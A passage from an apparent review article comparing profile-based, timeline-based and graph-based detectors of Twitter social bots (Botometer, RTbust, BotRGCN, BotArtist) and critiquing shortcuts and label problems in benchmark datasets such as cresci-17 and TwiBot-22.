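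The likely reason is that humans resemble each other more than different types of bots do. When the team separated the three types of bots in the cresci-17 dataset, the most useful feature for detecting them differed by type. For traditional spam bots, it was how much the use of adjectives varied, since these bots advertise products. For bots that supported or attacked political candidates, it was a measure of emotional tone. For fake followers, it was the ratio of friends to followers.

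Version 4 has a separate random forest for each type of bot. The team calls this design an ensemble of specialised classifiers. It consists of:

- a general classifier, trained on all the humans and all the bots, which is essentially version 3 and serves to recognise humans
- several specialised classifiers, each trained on one type of bot and an equal number of humans from all the datasets.

Every classifier gives the account a score *s* between 0 and 1, where higher means more bot-like. The general classifier has the index 0, and the specialised ones have the indices 1 to *n*. The ensemble then calculates each classifier's strength of evidence, *s*′:

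*s*′₀ = 1 − *s*₀

*s*′ᵢ = *s*ᵢ for *i* = 1 to *n*

The account receives the original score *s* of the classifier with the highest *s*′. The general classifier's score is subtracted from 1 because a low score from it is strong evidence that the account is human. The table shows two invented accounts and three specialised classifiers.

| Classifier | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| General | *s*₀ = 0.30, *s*′₀ = 0.70 | *s*₀ = 0.10, *s*′₀ = 0.90 |
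| Fake followers | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Spammers | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Political bots | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Winner | Fake followers | General |
| Final score | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Version 3 would have given account A a raw score of 0.30 and probably missed it. A bot only has to closely resemble one known type for version 4 to detect it. This was the main reason to expect version 4 to do better on unfamiliar bots, which may share habits with one type of known bot but not with bots in general.

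A single overconfident classifier can get a human flagged, and each additional classifier increases that risk. The team found 332 accounts labelled human that scored low in version 3 of Botometer and high in version 4. They inspected 50 and concluded that most of the labels were out of date. Some accounts had been inactive for years, and others had started posting spam or were now controlled by outside apps.

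The ensemble is also easier to update, because the developers can add a classifier for a new type of bot without changing the others. The team tested this by adding accounts to the training data, 50 at a time, from a dataset that neither version had trained on. Version 4 improved faster than version 3, in which more than 67,000 old accounts diluted the effect of the new ones.

For the main comparison, the team tested both versions on six datasets left out of training, and then on the same datasets combined, with duplicates removed.

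| Test | Measure | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six datasets | Precision | 52% | 64% |
| | Recall | 42% | 84% |
| | F1 | 47% | 73% |
| Combined dataset | Precision | 70% | 70% |
| | Recall | 77% | 86% |
| | F1 | 73% | 77% |

Precision didn't fall in either test, so the extra classifiers don't seem to have caused many false alarms. Version 4 is probably better at finding unfamiliar bots, but the size of the improvement is less certain and depends on which bots they are. The average counts all six datasets equally, though one has only 27 bots and three contain some of the same accounts. Two also contain bots from version 4's training data, but version 4 still did better on both when the team removed these bots from training. The combined dataset is also unbalanced, because 75% of its bots come from cresci-stock, the dataset of coordinated stock-market bots.

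The new design performed about as well as version 3 on familiar bots, with an AUC of 0.96 in cross-validation compared with 0.97. The deployed version had an AUC of 0.99, but by then the team had added most of the test datasets to its training data.

The live service reported scores for six types of bot: fake follower, spammer, self-declared, astroturf (political bots and accounts that follow each other in large numbers), financial and other. These gave users some idea of why an account had a high score. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues calibrated the ensemble's scores in their experiments but left them uncalibrated in the live service because the raw scores already matched the labels well.

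### Small sets of timeline features

A behaviour-based detector can work with far fewer than a thousand features. De Nicola and colleagues compared Botometer's score with much smaller feature sets, including one based on the timeline. A timeline-based set can consist of little more than the proportions of an account's posts that are reposts or contain a link, a hashtag or a mention.

The two accounts with similar profiles described earlier, one posting poetry and the other selling fake watches, can differ in how often they post links. If 190 of the seller's last 200 posts contain a link and four of the poet's do, their link rates are 0.95 and 0.02. Finding this difference takes just one API call per account. A researcher can calculate the rates and train a classifier on an ordinary computer, without sending anything to an outside service such as Botometer.

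Rates alone don't prove that an account is automated. A newspaper's account, for example, links to something in almost every post, whether a person or a program runs it. Rates also don't capture the order and timing of posts, so they can't show whether several accounts act together.

### Finding coordinated reposters

Botometer scores accounts one at a time, so, like a profile-only detector, it is weak at detecting coordination. This matters more as bots improve. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) notes that newer bots resemble genuine accounts more than they resemble older bots. But a group of bots with a common purpose may still act alike.

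In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) looked for such groups using only the times of reposts and of the original posts. They collected all 10 million Italian-language reposts from two weeks in June 2018. They kept the 63,762 accounts that averaged between 2 and 50 reposts a day, which excluded bots that were obvious from their activity level.

RTbust turns each account's reposts into a sequence that records the times of the original posts and the length of the pauses between reposts. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduces each sequence to eight numbers. Accounts with similar habits get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm looks for dense groups. RTbust labels every account in a group as a bot and all others as human, on the assumption that humans are too varied to form dense groups. It needs no labelled accounts for training.

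On about 1,000 hand-labelled accounts, RTbust had a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.87. Botometer's recall was 0.31 and its F1 was 0.43, so it missed more than two-thirds of these bots despite using a thousand features. The comparison slightly favours RTbust, because Mazza and colleagues chose some of its settings using the same labelled accounts.

Replacing the autoencoder with 12 hand-made features, such as the average delay before a repost and the variety of accounts reposted, gave an F1 of 0.63. Labelling every account a bot would have given 0.68, since 51% of the labelled accounts were bots. Timing data are evidently not enough without a good way of comparing them.

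RTbust also found two unlabelled groups. One had 44 accounts that reposted almost nothing but two car brands and a motoring site. The other had almost 300 accounts that promoted the Italian pop singer Valerio Scanu. Devoted fans might also repost the same singer all day, so the synchronised timing is better evidence of automation than the choice of subject.

### Graph neural networks

Another way to use the relationships between accounts is to look at who follows whom. A graph neural network treats accounts as points and follow relationships as links, and combines each account's data with that of its contacts. *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) presents one designed for bots that are hard to recognise individually, some of which use stolen names and photos and hide a few malicious posts among many harmless ones.

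BotRGCN starts by describing each account with a list of numbers that represent its posts, profile description, six numerical properties such as the follower count, and eleven settings such as the verified badge. The language model RoBERTa converts the posts and description into numbers.

The network then updates every account's numbers using those of its contacts. Reduced to a single number per account, the update is:

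new value = *a* × own value + *b* × average of the accounts it follows + *c* × average of its followers

In the full model, each value is a list of numbers, and *a*, *b* and *c* are matrices that the network learns in training. For a simpler example, suppose each value is a single number, and higher means more bot-like. An account has a value of 0.2, the accounts it follows average 0.9, and its followers average 0.8. With a weight of 0.4 on its own value and 0.3 on each average, its new value is 0.08 + 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.59, so it now looks suspicious because of the accounts it is connected to.

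BotRGCN performs this update twice. After the first update, each account's value contains information about its direct contacts. After the second, it also contains information about their contacts.

The two directions of following have separate weights because they provide different evidence. Any bot can follow a celebrity, but getting the celebrity to follow it back is much harder. *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), which describes a later model, found that using both kinds of links worked better than a reduced graph.

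In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) measured how much the links between accounts contribute to BotRGCN's performance by removing the graph and keeping the other data. The F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on the TwiBot-20 dataset, which has 11,826 labelled accounts, and from 0.58 to 0.41 on the newer TwiBot-22 dataset, which has a million accounts.

The larger drop, on TwiBot-22, may partly reflect labels that favour detectors that use the graph. Experts labelled only 1,000 of the accounts, and the team generated the other labels with the help of eight hand-written rules and seven classifiers. Three of those classifiers were graph neural networks, including one of the same type as BotRGCN. The smaller drop, on TwiBot-20, is more convincing because that dataset's labels came from crowdworkers, although they also make mistakes.

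TwiBot-20 includes about 18 additional accounts for every labelled one to provide data on contacts. But it has only 227,979 follow links, about one per account, so BotRGCN's results on it are based on a small sample of each account's real contacts.

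## How large the accuracy gap is

Published comparisons differ on which kind of detector is more accurate and by how much. On the same set of Italian accounts, the AUC of a profile-only detector is 0.11 lower than Botometer's in one paper and 0.25 higher in another. Most of this variation comes from how researchers trained and tested the detectors. When training and testing conditions match, behavioural data usually add little accuracy, but they noticeably improve detection of accounts that coordinate their reposts.

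### Botometer against 20 profile features

Yang and colleagues compared their profile-only random forest with version 3 of Botometer on four datasets that neither model was trained on. They also tested a profile-only forest trained on the same eight datasets as Botometer. The table shows the AUCs.

| Test dataset | Botometer | Profile-only, same eight training datasets | Profile-only, five selected training datasets |
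|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki-verified (self-declared bots and verified users) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| midterm-18 (accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| gilani-17 (accounts of varying popularity) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| rtbust (Italian accounts that reposted others) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The middle column is a fairer test of the features than the first and last columns, because it compares a profile-only forest with Botometer using the same training datasets. The forest did worse on all four tests, by 0.01 to 0.14. Selecting better training data then raised its average by 0.08, which happened to make up for the missing features. As a result, the averages in the first and last columns are no better with a thousand features than with 20. The team didn't try the same selection with Botometer's features, so nobody knows whether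 Botometer would have improved too.

The last column also somewhat overstates the forest's performance, because the team used these four tests to choose the forest. However, they made the comparison harder for the forest in one respect by setting the verified badge, one of the 20 features, to "no" for every human in botwiki-verified. The badge would otherwise have identified all of them as human.

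At a threshold of 0.5, the selected forest had higher precision than Botometer on all four datasets. Its recall was higher on two of them but lower on gilani-17 and rtbust, where people had labelled the accounts by hand and the bots behaved in many different ways.

The two detectors often disagree about individual accounts. The rank correlation between their scores on 100,000 random accounts was 0.60. It was also 0.60 for the forest trained on Botometer's own datasets, so the disagreement probably comes from the features rather than the training data. These accounts have no labels, so the correlation can't show which detector was right. A researcher who replaces Botometer with a profile-only detector will probably get a different list of bots, even if the overall accuracy is similar.

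### Profile features against timeline features

De Nicola and colleagues compared the two kinds of data more directly, using accounts they downloaded in July 2020. They gave five standard learning algorithms one of four inputs at a time:

- 15 profile features, including counts, account age and whether the profile has a picture
- four timeline features: the shares of posts that are reposts or contain a link, a hashtag or a mention
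- the probability of automation from Botometer version 3, using its language-independent model
- the share of posts sent from unofficial Twitter apps.

They tested each combination with ten-fold cross-validation on five sets of accounts. The table shows the AUC of the best algorithm for the first three inputs.

| Accounts | Bots | Humans | Profile | Timeline | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
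| Self-declared bots and celebrities | 642 | 4,375 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.951 |
| Self-declared bots and verified users | 642 | 1,919 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.919 |
| Fake followers and verified users | 217 | 1,919 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| Stock-market accounts | 5,619 | 3,888 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.839 |
| rtbust | 303 | 308 | 0.841 | 0.877 | 0.592 |

The profile and timeline columns never differ by more than 0.04. Timeline features were clearly better only on rtbust, where they scored higher with all five algorithms. On the stock-market accounts, the best profile result was slightly higher than the best timeline result, but timeline features scored higher with four of the five algorithms. It is a bit surprising that profiles work at all for the stock-market bots, since the bots' coordination isn't visible in any single profile.

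The fourth input, the share of posts from unofficial apps, had an AUC of up to 0.98 for self-declared bots but no more than 0.64 in the other three sets. Knowing which app an account uses therefore mostly helps identify bots that don't hide, and profile-only detectors lose less on other bots by not having this information.

Botometer had the lowest AUC of the three inputs in the table in all five sets, but this is weak evidence about behavioural data. The profile and timeline classifiers were trained on 90% of the accounts in each set and tested on the rest, so they could learn details such as how often an Italian repost bot uses hashtags. The classifiers for Botometer received only one score per account, from a model trained elsewhere. They could choose the best threshold for that score, but they couldn't adapt the thousand features behind it.

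The profile features also include account age, which may reveal an account's source in the three datasets that combine bots from one source with humans from another.

The choice of accounts favours behavioural data. De Nicola and colleagues kept only accounts that were still online and had at least 400 posts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that a bot detector's scores hardly change beyond 400 posts, so these are close to ideal conditions for detecting bots from their timelines. The filter also removed most fake followers, which tend to post little. Of the 1,088 fake followers in the original dataset, 699 were still online and 217 had enough posts. When the minimum was lowered to between 100 and 300 posts, the AUC of the timeline features on fake followers dropped from above 0.9 to about 0.74.

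### BotArtist against Botometer

*BotArtist*, the comparison that covers the most datasets, reports F1 scores for its own profile-only detector and for Botometer on nine datasets. Its detector had trained on a portion of the combined data from all nine.

| Dataset | Share of bots in the full dataset | BotArtist | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| midterm-18 | 84% | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| TwiBot-20 | 56% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
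| cresci-15 (fake followers) | 63% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| TwiBot-22 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| cresci-stock | 53% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| rtbust | 51% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| cresci-17 (spam bots and fake followers) | 76% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| botometer-feedback | 27% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| gilani-17 | 44% | 0.40 | 0.77 |

BotArtist is ahead on five datasets and Botometer on four. The average F1 is 0.685 for BotArtist and 0.635 for Botometer, but without the midterm-18 dataset, Botometer leads by 0.657 to 0.648.

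The paper also pools the test accounts from all nine datasets, which gives an F1 of 0.637 for BotArtist and 0.453 for Botometer. TwiBot-22 contains a million of the roughly 1.1 million labelled accounts. If each dataset contributed the same share of its accounts to the test, about 91% of the pooled accounts come from TwiBot-22, and the gap mainly reflects performance on that dataset.

The main problem is again unequal training. BotArtist was trained on examples from every dataset, while Botometer's F1 scores match those in an earlier benchmark by Feng and colleagues, who used Botometer without retraining it. Botometer had an advantage on at least two datasets, cresci-17 and botometer-feedback, which were already in its training data, and it scored higher than BotArtist on both.

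Botometer's large lead on gilani-17 also depends on how BotArtist was trained. When BotArtist was trained on gilani-17 alone, its F1 there was 0.76, almost the same as Botometer's 0.77. When it was trained on the pooled data, its F1 fell to 0.40. The *BotArtist* paper reports an even larger drop for Yang and colleagues' 20 features, from 0.72 to 0.04. Each set of features stayed the same, so the drops were probably caused by the pooled training data, which consist mostly of TwiBot-22 accounts.

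The paper's first experiment avoids this problem by training and testing each detector on one dataset at a time. BotArtist had the highest average F1 (0.83) of the detectors with results on all nine datasets. But five of the datasets contain no posts, so detectors designed to use timelines had to work without them. On cresci-17 and cresci-15, which do have posts, the best timeline-based detector on each scored 0.99, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 for BotArtist.

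### TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and the follow graph

Feng and colleagues reimplemented 35 detectors and tested them on the same nine datasets. The detectors include Yang and colleagues' 20-feature random forest, listed as SGBot, and several graph neural networks. The most informative results are for TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, which contain profiles, posts and follow links.

| Detector | Data used | F1 on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | F1 on TwiBot-22 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
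|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGBot | Profile | 0.85 | 82% | 0.37 | 75% |
| BotRGCN | Profile, posts, graph | 0.87 | 86% | 0.58 | 80% |
| RGT | Profile, posts, graph | 0.88 | 87% | 0.43 | 77% |
| BotRGCN or RGT with the graph removed | Profile, posts | 0.84 | 83% | 0.41 | 75% |
| Botometer | Profile, posts, mentions | 0.53 | 53% | 0.43 | 50% |

RGT is the later graph model that distinguishes between types of links. BotRGCN and RGT describe each account with the same data and differ only in how they use its contacts, so the version without a graph is the same for both.

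The gap is small on TwiBot-20. SGBot's F1 is about 0.03 below that of the best graph models and slightly above that of the version with posts but no graph. So on these accounts, reading the posts with a language model was no better than using 20 numbers from the profile.

On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN leads SGBot by 0.21, a much larger gap, mostly because its recall is higher. Working out recall from the published figures requires the share of bots among the test accounts, which can be estimated from the results of two weaker detectors. Beskow and Carley's name-only detector flagged almost no accounts and was right 70.6% of the time, while another detector flagged almost all of them and was right 30.4% of the time. About 29% of the test accounts must therefore have been bots, twice the share in the full dataset. Combined with the published figures, that share implies that SGBot found about a quarter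 of the bots and BotRGCN almost half, and that a bit over 70% of the accounts each one flagged were bots.

A lower threshold would increase SGBot's recall but reduce its precision, so the gap may be largely due to the choice of threshold. BotArtist's result supports this. With a tuned threshold and 49 candidate profile features, it reached an F1 of 0.58 when trained on TwiBot-22 alone, the same as BotRGCN. The comparison assumes that BotArtist used the benchmark's split into training and test accounts, as the paper reports. The highest F1 in the benchmark, 0.59, came from a detector that uses profiles and posts but no graph.

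Three of the nine datasets include a follow graph: cresci-15, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. When trained on each separately, BotRGCN averages an F1 of 0.81 across the three and BotArtist averages 0.80.

Removing the graph lowered F1 on TwiBot-22 by 0.16 for the neural network BotRGCN but by only 0.02 for RGT, another neural network that used the same links, so the benefit of the graph depends on the model as well as on the data. Feng and colleagues also removed the "graph" features from four other detectors. The largest drop, from 0.37 to 0.11 on TwiBot-22, was for a detector whose only graph features were the numbers of friends and followers. Both numbers are in the user object, so this drop is evidence of how useful profile data are.

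The graph may help more with unfamiliar communities. Feng and colleagues divided part of TwiBot-22 into ten communities of 10,000 accounts each, trained several detectors on one community and tested them on another. BotRGCN had the highest average accuracy, nearly four percentage points above RGT. All ten communities were labelled by the same procedure, though, so this test is easier than one on a dataset that someone else collected and labelled.

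### One set of Italian accounts, many results

Training on labelled accounts from the rtbust dataset itself raised the AUC on that dataset by about 0.25, far more than any choice of features did. Yang and colleagues' selected forest had an AUC of 0.60 on rtbust. A forest they trained on rtbust with the same 20 features had an AUC of 0.87 in five-fold cross-validation. De Nicola and colleagues got a similar 0.84 with their 15 profile features.

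A fair comparison has to keep this factor constant:

- If both detectors train on rtbust, the AUC is 0.84 with profile features and 0.88 with timeline features.
- If both train elsewhere, it is 0.57 or 0.60 with profile features and 0.71 with Botometer.

Behavioural data give higher accuracy in both cases. Profile features appeared to outperform Botometer in De Nicola and colleagues' experiment, 0.84 to 0.59, but only the profile-based detector was trained on rtbust.

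Botometer's AUC is 0.71 in one paper and 0.59 in the other. One possible reason is that Mazza and colleagues selected these accounts for what they reposted in June 2018, whereas De Nicola and colleagues downloaded the data in July 2020. By then, the 200 recent posts that Botometer samples would have been completely different for most active accounts. The filter for surviving accounts with 400 posts may also have contributed.

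Botometer's F1 on rtbust varies even more, from 0.43 in Mazza and colleagues' test to 0.79 in Feng and colleagues' benchmark. Botometer's accuracy in the benchmark was 69%, which is only compatible with an F1 of 0.79 if at least 58% of the scored accounts were bots. Flagging every account in such a sample would give an F1 of at least 0.73, so 0.79 is a weak result. The sample was also very small, because Feng and colleagues tested on a tenth of each dataset, which is about 69 accounts for rtbust, and Botometer may not have been able to score all of them.

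A profile-only detector can match a specialised one when it is trained on rtbust. BotArtist reached an F1 of 0.88 after training on rtbust alone, compared with 0.87 for Mazza and colleagues' repost-timing method. But the timing method doesn't need labelled accounts, which someone investigating a new group of repost bots usually won't have. Profile data are weakest in that situation.

### Why Botometer has an AUC of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.46

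On midterm-18, Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.96 for Botometer, which is excellent, but Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.46, which is poor. Missing accounts can explain most of the gap.

Twitter suspended most of the midterm bots after the elections, and Botometer can only score accounts that still exist. Profile-only detectors could use the stored profiles of the whole dataset, in which 84% of the accounts are bots. For Botometer, the published accuracy and F1 show that the share must have been much lower. Its accuracy was 89.5%, so it made 105 errors per 1,000 accounts. F1 can also be written as

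F1 = 2 × bots found / (2 × bots found + errors)

With 105 errors per 1,000 accounts, an F1 of 0.46 means that Botometer correctly identified about 45 bots per 1,000. At most, about 150 in 1,000 accounts (15%) were bots, which assumes that every error was a missed bot.

The table shows how much this matters for the detector from the earlier example, which flags 80% of bots and 10% of humans. It compares how the detector would do on two samples of 1,000 accounts. The first sample has the same share of bots as the full dataset, and the second has a share chosen to match Botometer's published results.

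| Sample | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 840 bots, 160 humans | 672 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.88 |
| 56 bots, 944 humans | 45 | 94 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 89.5% | 0.46 |

The detector is equally good in both rows and would have the same AUC, but its F1 drops from 0.88 to 0.46 because most of the bots are gone. Botometer's actual recall on midterm-18 may have been different, so the example shows only that a good detector can have an F1 of 0.46. BotArtist's 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, since flagging every account in the full dataset would already give an F1 of 0.91.

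Profile-only detectors cover more accounts because they can still classify suspended ones, but this doesn't mean that profiles separate midterm bots from humans twice as well as behaviour does.

A detector's F1 at a fixed threshold also depends on which threshold was chosen. De Nicola and colleagues found that the best threshold for Botometer's probability of automation, adjusted for the share of bots in each set, was 0.4 for the stock-market accounts but only 0.02 for the Italian accounts in rtbust. Using 0.4 for both sets would miss many of the Italian bots, while using 0.02 would flag far more of the humans who post about shares. The studies that Carnegie Mellon University lists used bot-score thresholds from 0.25 to 0.76.

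Recall can also depend on the share of bots in the training data. In De Nicola and colleagues' set of fake followers and verified users, 10% of the accounts were bots, and the best profile-only classifier found 73% of them. After the team removed verified users until bots made up 40%, the same algorithm found 85%. Recall with Botometer's score also rose, from 55% to 69%.

### Comparisons with fewer differences between the detectors

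Few studies come close to a good comparison, which would require training both kinds of detector on the same accounts, testing them on the same unfamiliar accounts, and setting their thresholds without looking at the test labels.

In *Evaluation of social bot detection models*, Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk (2022) trained a detector that uses the same ten profile fields as Ferrara's. They compared its results with published results for Botometer on the same two datasets, cresci-17 and botometer-feedback.

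| Training data | Test data | F1 with ten profile fields | F1 with Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-17 | cresci-17 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| botometer-feedback | botometer-feedback | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| botometer-feedback | cresci-17 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| cresci-17 | botometer-feedback | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The F1 scores were calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. Botometer leads by 0.22 in both cross-domain tests, which fits the pattern that behavioural data help most with unfamiliar bots. The gap would probably be smaller with a stronger profile-only detector, because the one tested used ten raw fields, without the growth rates and name features that Yang and colleagues added. The two copies of cresci-17 also differed in size, as Torusdağ and colleagues point out.

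A second result from the same paper is misleading because it uses a profile-only detector's scores for Botometer. Torusdağ and colleagues report that Botometer had the highest AUC in 30 of 42 cross-dataset tests against two profile-only detectors. But they took the AUCs they give for Botometer from a figure in Yang and colleagues' paper that shows results for the 20-feature profile-only forest. The tests therefore compare three profile-only detectors, and they show that such detectors vary a lot in quality, so any one of them may not be representative.

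More recent studies tend to favour profile data, although they don't settle the question either. Katyal compared profile and text features on the same accounts and found an AUC of 0.98 for profiles and 0.84 for text. DeLong's test, which checks whether two AUCs from the same accounts differ by more than chance would explain, gave a *p*-value below 0.001. But the comparison was in-domain, on a dataset where the verified badge alone identifies nearly half of the humans. Text features also leave out other behaviour, such as the timing of posts.

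*Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.72 on TwiBot-22 for models that rely mainly on profile data, with little improvement from adding text and images. These scores are not directly comparable with BotRGCN's 0.58 because the study used a sample with equal numbers of bots and humans, in which flagging every account as a bot already gives an F1 of 0.67. The paper states that the balanced sample inflates its F1.

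*CSC* (2026) sets the threshold more carefully. It tests graph-based, text-based and tabular detectors on TwiBot-22 in a single pipeline and chooses the threshold using only validation accounts, which are separate from the test accounts. The stated reason is that results on difficult benchmarks such as TwiBot-22 are sensitive to the threshold. This sensitivity is further evidence that the gap between SGBot and BotRGCN is partly due to thresholds.

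Detectors that use behavioural data may also transfer less well to new datasets than the results for Botometer suggest. According to *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, the purpose of an account's posts, such as presenting oneself or telling an anecdote, helps to distinguish bots from humans and adds information that profiles lack. The difference was larger in the newer dataset. However, the purposes of bots' posts varied substantially between datasets, so a detector that learns them from one group of bots may misclassify another.

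### The gap by type of bot

The table lists the comparisons in which both detectors had similar access to training data. Each pair gives the profile-only result, then the behaviour-based one. For unseen datasets, the profile-only range covers Yang and colleagues' two random forests, one trained on Botometer's training data and the other on selected data.

| Type of bot | Trained on the same dataset | Tested on an unseen dataset | Lead of behavioural data |
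|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots | AUC 1.00 and 1.00 | AUC 0.91–0.99 and 0.92 | None to 0.01 |
| Fake followers with at least 400 posts | AUC 0.94 and 0.94 | – | None |
| Spam bots and fake followers (cresci-17) | F1 0.97 and 0.99 | – | 0.02 |
| Stock-market bots | AUC 0.88 and 0.87 | – | None |
| Political bots (midterm-18) | – | AUC 0.83–0.99 and 0.96 | None to 0.13 |
| Mixed bots (gilani-17) | – | AUC 0.64–0.68 and 0.67 | None to 0.03 |
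| Mixed bots (TwiBot-20) | F1 0.85 and 0.88 | – | 0.03 |
| Mixed bots (TwiBot-22) | F1 0.58 and 0.59 | – | 0.01 |
| Coordinated reposters (rtbust) | AUC 0.84 and 0.88 | AUC 0.57–0.60 and 0.71 | 0.04 if familiar, 0.11–0.14 if not |

For self-declared bots, fake followers, spam bots and mixed populations, a well-trained profile-only detector scores at most about 0.03 lower in AUC or F1 than one that uses behavioural data. For the midterm bots, the gap ranges from zero to 0.13, depending on the training data. Coordinated reposters are the only type for which behavioural data gave better results on both familiar and unseen datasets. For them, the gap is small if the detector has trained on similar accounts, but exceeds 0.1 if it hasn't. Even where the gap exceeds 0.1, Botometer's AUC of 0.71 is too low to rely on for judging individual accounts.

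## Whether the accuracy figures can be trusted

Accuracy figures for bot detectors measure agreement with a dataset's labels, which may be wrong or too easy to predict. Platforms keep their own bot detection secret, so researchers have to find and label bots themselves. A detector can then get a high score by learning how the researchers found the accounts, without learning how bots differ from humans. Researchers call this a shortcut.

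### How accounts get their labels

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) traced how the creators of the most widely used Twitter datasets collected and labelled the accounts in them. The table lists the main ways of finding bots and a shortcut that each could leave for a classifier.

| Method | Example | Possible shortcut |
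|---|---|---|
| People inspect accounts and decide | TwiBot-20, gilani-17 | Whatever the annotators consider suspicious |
| Researchers buy fake followers | vendor-purchased | Few posts and similar ages, because dealers create these accounts in bulk |
| Owners declare their bots | The Botwiki list | The word "bot" in the name or description |
| Decoy accounts (honeypots) attract bots | caverlee | A creation date close to the start of the collection |
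| Researchers look for coordination | cresci-stock | The same pattern that the researchers searched for |

The accounts labelled human can also contain shortcuts. Many datasets use celebrities or verified users, who have far more followers than most people.

Nobody has shown that people are good at recognising bots, although human annotation seems the safest method. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were more likely to take an account for a bot if they disagreed with its opinions. Some teams also discard accounts that their annotators disagree about. This removes the hardest cases from the test, so the accuracy looks higher than it would be on a real platform.

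Labels can also come from other detectors, as most do in TwiBot-22. Feng and colleagues trained these detectors on accounts that 17 experts from their own research group had labelled, with five people judging each account. Three of the detectors used profile data such as creation date, follower count and name length. A profile-only detector trained on TwiBot-22 therefore partly learns to reproduce the judgements of earlier profile-only detectors.

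The final labels agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the 200 accounts set aside for checking. That may be only slightly better than labelling every account human, which would have agreed with the experts 86% of the time if they considered 14% of these accounts bots, the same share as in the finished dataset.

### Datasets that one or two questions can solve

Hays and colleagues tested whether popular datasets contain shortcuts by training very small decision trees on them, each limited to four yes-or-no tests per account. They chose datasets that several peer-reviewed papers had used, and compared each tree with the best published result they could find. Each tree could use only the kinds of data that the best detector had used.

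| Dataset | Most tests per account | Accuracy of the small tree | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-17 | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| midterm-18 | 1 | 97% | 98% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% |
| pan-19 (from a bot detection competition) | 2 | 92% | 95% |
| caverlee | 2 | 91% | 99% |
| cresci-15 | 3 | 98% | 99% |
| botometer-feedback | 3 | 80% | 81% |
| gilani-17 | 3 | 77% | 86% |
| yang-13 (accounts sharing malicious links) | 4 | 96% | 99% |
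| rtbust | 4 | 71% | 93% |

The small tree came within five percentage points of the best detector on seven of the ten datasets. The gap in F1 score was larger on botometer-feedback and yang-13, where bots are in the minority.

On cresci-17, a decision tree with a single test, whether the account had posted the word "earthquake", classified 98% of the accounts correctly. The humans in this dataset came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. When someone posted about an earthquake, an automated account replied with a question, and the researchers counted those who answered as human. The rule would be useless elsewhere, and would even label a bot that posts earthquake warnings as human.

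In the caverlee dataset, creation date was an important feature. The honeypots that caught its bots ran for about eight months from December 2009, and very few of those bots were more than a month old when collection began. This makes Yang and colleagues' decision to leave account age out of their 20 features look sensible.

If simple rules work because bots really are easy to recognise, a detector trained on some datasets should do well on others. Hays and colleagues checked this by training random forests on all but one dataset and testing them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.55 on TwiBot-20, 0.53 on rtbust and 0.52 on gilani-17. The forests did much better on cresci-17 (0.84) and cresci-15 (0.83), but these two datasets have accounts in common.

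These forests used at most four features: the numbers of followers, friends, posts and lists. The test therefore probably underestimates what a better profile-only detector can do. Yang and colleagues' 20-feature forest separated the midterm bots from humans almost perfectly without training on them, while Hays and colleagues' forest had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. But Yang and colleagues' forest also did poorly on gilani-17 and rtbust, so additional profile features don't make a detector accurate on every dataset.

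Even datasets of the same type of bot differ from each other. Hays and colleagues used a single test to tell which of two datasets a fake follower came from, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94. A small decision tree that identified which of seven datasets a spam bot came from reached 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. In one of these datasets, most bots had liked several posts, while the other spam bots had not. This is also a problem for version 4 of Botometer, because its classifier for fake followers may only have learned to recognise accounts sold by a few dealers.

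### Why near-perfect profile-only scores deserve suspicion

Many shortcuts are in the user object, which contains the creation date, the verified badge and the number of likes. A profile-only detector receives these fields directly and has few other inputs. Behaviour-based detectors can use shortcuts too, such as the word "earthquake" in posts. But a near-perfect score from a handful of profile fields is more surprising, and the way researchers collected the accounts often explains it better than the quality of the detector does.

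TwiBot-20 was collected by starting from well-known users and adding accounts connected to them, and the verified accounts were automatically labelled human. A decision tree that checks only whether an account is verified has an F1 of 0.86 on this dataset. Yang and colleagues' random forest, which uses verification and 19 other features, had an F1 of 0.85 in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, where the best graph models had 0.88. The forest's closeness to those models is therefore little evidence of what its other 19 features contribute.

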